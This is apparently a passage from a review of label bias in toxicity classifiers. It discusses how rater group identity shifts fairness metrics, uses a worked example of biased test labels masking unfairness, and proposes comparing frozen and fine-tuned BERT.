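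The labels also affected which identities caused false alarms. On the template sentences, the model trained on control labels had a low BPSN AUC for "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim". With the LGBTQ raters' labels, it rose for all four terms, though only slightly for "gay". With the African American raters' labels, it rose for "muslim" but fell for "gay" and "queer". All three models were trained on the same comments, so changing the labels alone seems able to move a gap from one group to another. However, there was only one model per rater pool, so some of these shifts could be noise.

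*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), a more recent dataset that covers more groups, contains ratings of 6,822 artificial posts about eight groups. Half the ratings came from members of the group in question and half from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. When they disagreed about posts on women, LGBTQ people, Jews and Black people, outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. Random disagreement among so few raters could account for part of the 27.5%, but not easily for these differences in direction.

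Existing moderation tools agreed with the group members' labels only 63.6% of the time on average. About 40% of the posts are toxic, so a tool that never flagged anything would agree about 60% of the time. Members of the same group can also disagree about labels. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which studies slurs that communities have reclaimed, argues that dividing raters into insiders and outsiders overlooks this disagreement.

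### How biased labels can hide unfairness

The usual fairness measures compare a classifier's decisions with the recorded labels. As *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out, this assumes that the labels are right, and researchers rarely measure whether they are. For example, suppose a test set has 1,000 comments about one group, and members of the group would consider 200 of them toxic. The raters label those 200 as toxic, but also 80 of the 800 harmless ones.

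| | Classifier that copies the raters | Classifier that agrees with the group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the recorded labels | 100% | 92% |
| False negative rate on the recorded labels | 0% | 28.6% |
| False positive rate by the group's own judgement | 10% | 0% |

If the raters make no such mistakes about a second group, the classifier that copies them appears to have no accuracy gap, while the one that agrees with the first group appears to have a gap of 8 points and to miss over a quarter of the abuse. A developer who trusted these measures would choose the classifier that copies the raters, even though it wrongly flags harmless comments.

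In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023) used datasets such as census and credit records, adding label errors and underrepresentation to the training data but not to the test data. As the bias grew, many fairness corrections became less accurate and less fair. A plain logistic regression trained on the original data was often more accurate and fairer than they were. The researchers could see this damage because they had trustworthy test labels, and the same errors in those labels would have hidden some of it.

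Frozen and fine-tuned BERT can both have this problem, because developers train and test both on the same kind of label. Fine-tuning could make it worse. Suppose raters tend to flag harmless posts in which gay people use a reclaimed slur. Frozen embeddings may not distinguish such posts well enough for a classifier head to learn the raters' habit, but full fine-tuning can adapt the encoder to it. The model would then agree more closely with the recorded labels, and the measured gap might narrow even as more of these gay users' harmless posts were removed. No study seems to have tested this.

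Researchers could run such a test with the ratings that Goyal and colleagues published. They could train a frozen and a fully fine-tuned BERT on ordinary Civil Comments labels, leaving out the 25,500 comments with the new ratings, and score both models on those comments against each rater pool's labels. If fine-tuning narrowed the gap when measured against the control raters' labels but not against the LGBTQ raters' labels, at least part of the apparent improvement would be closer agreement with the control raters.
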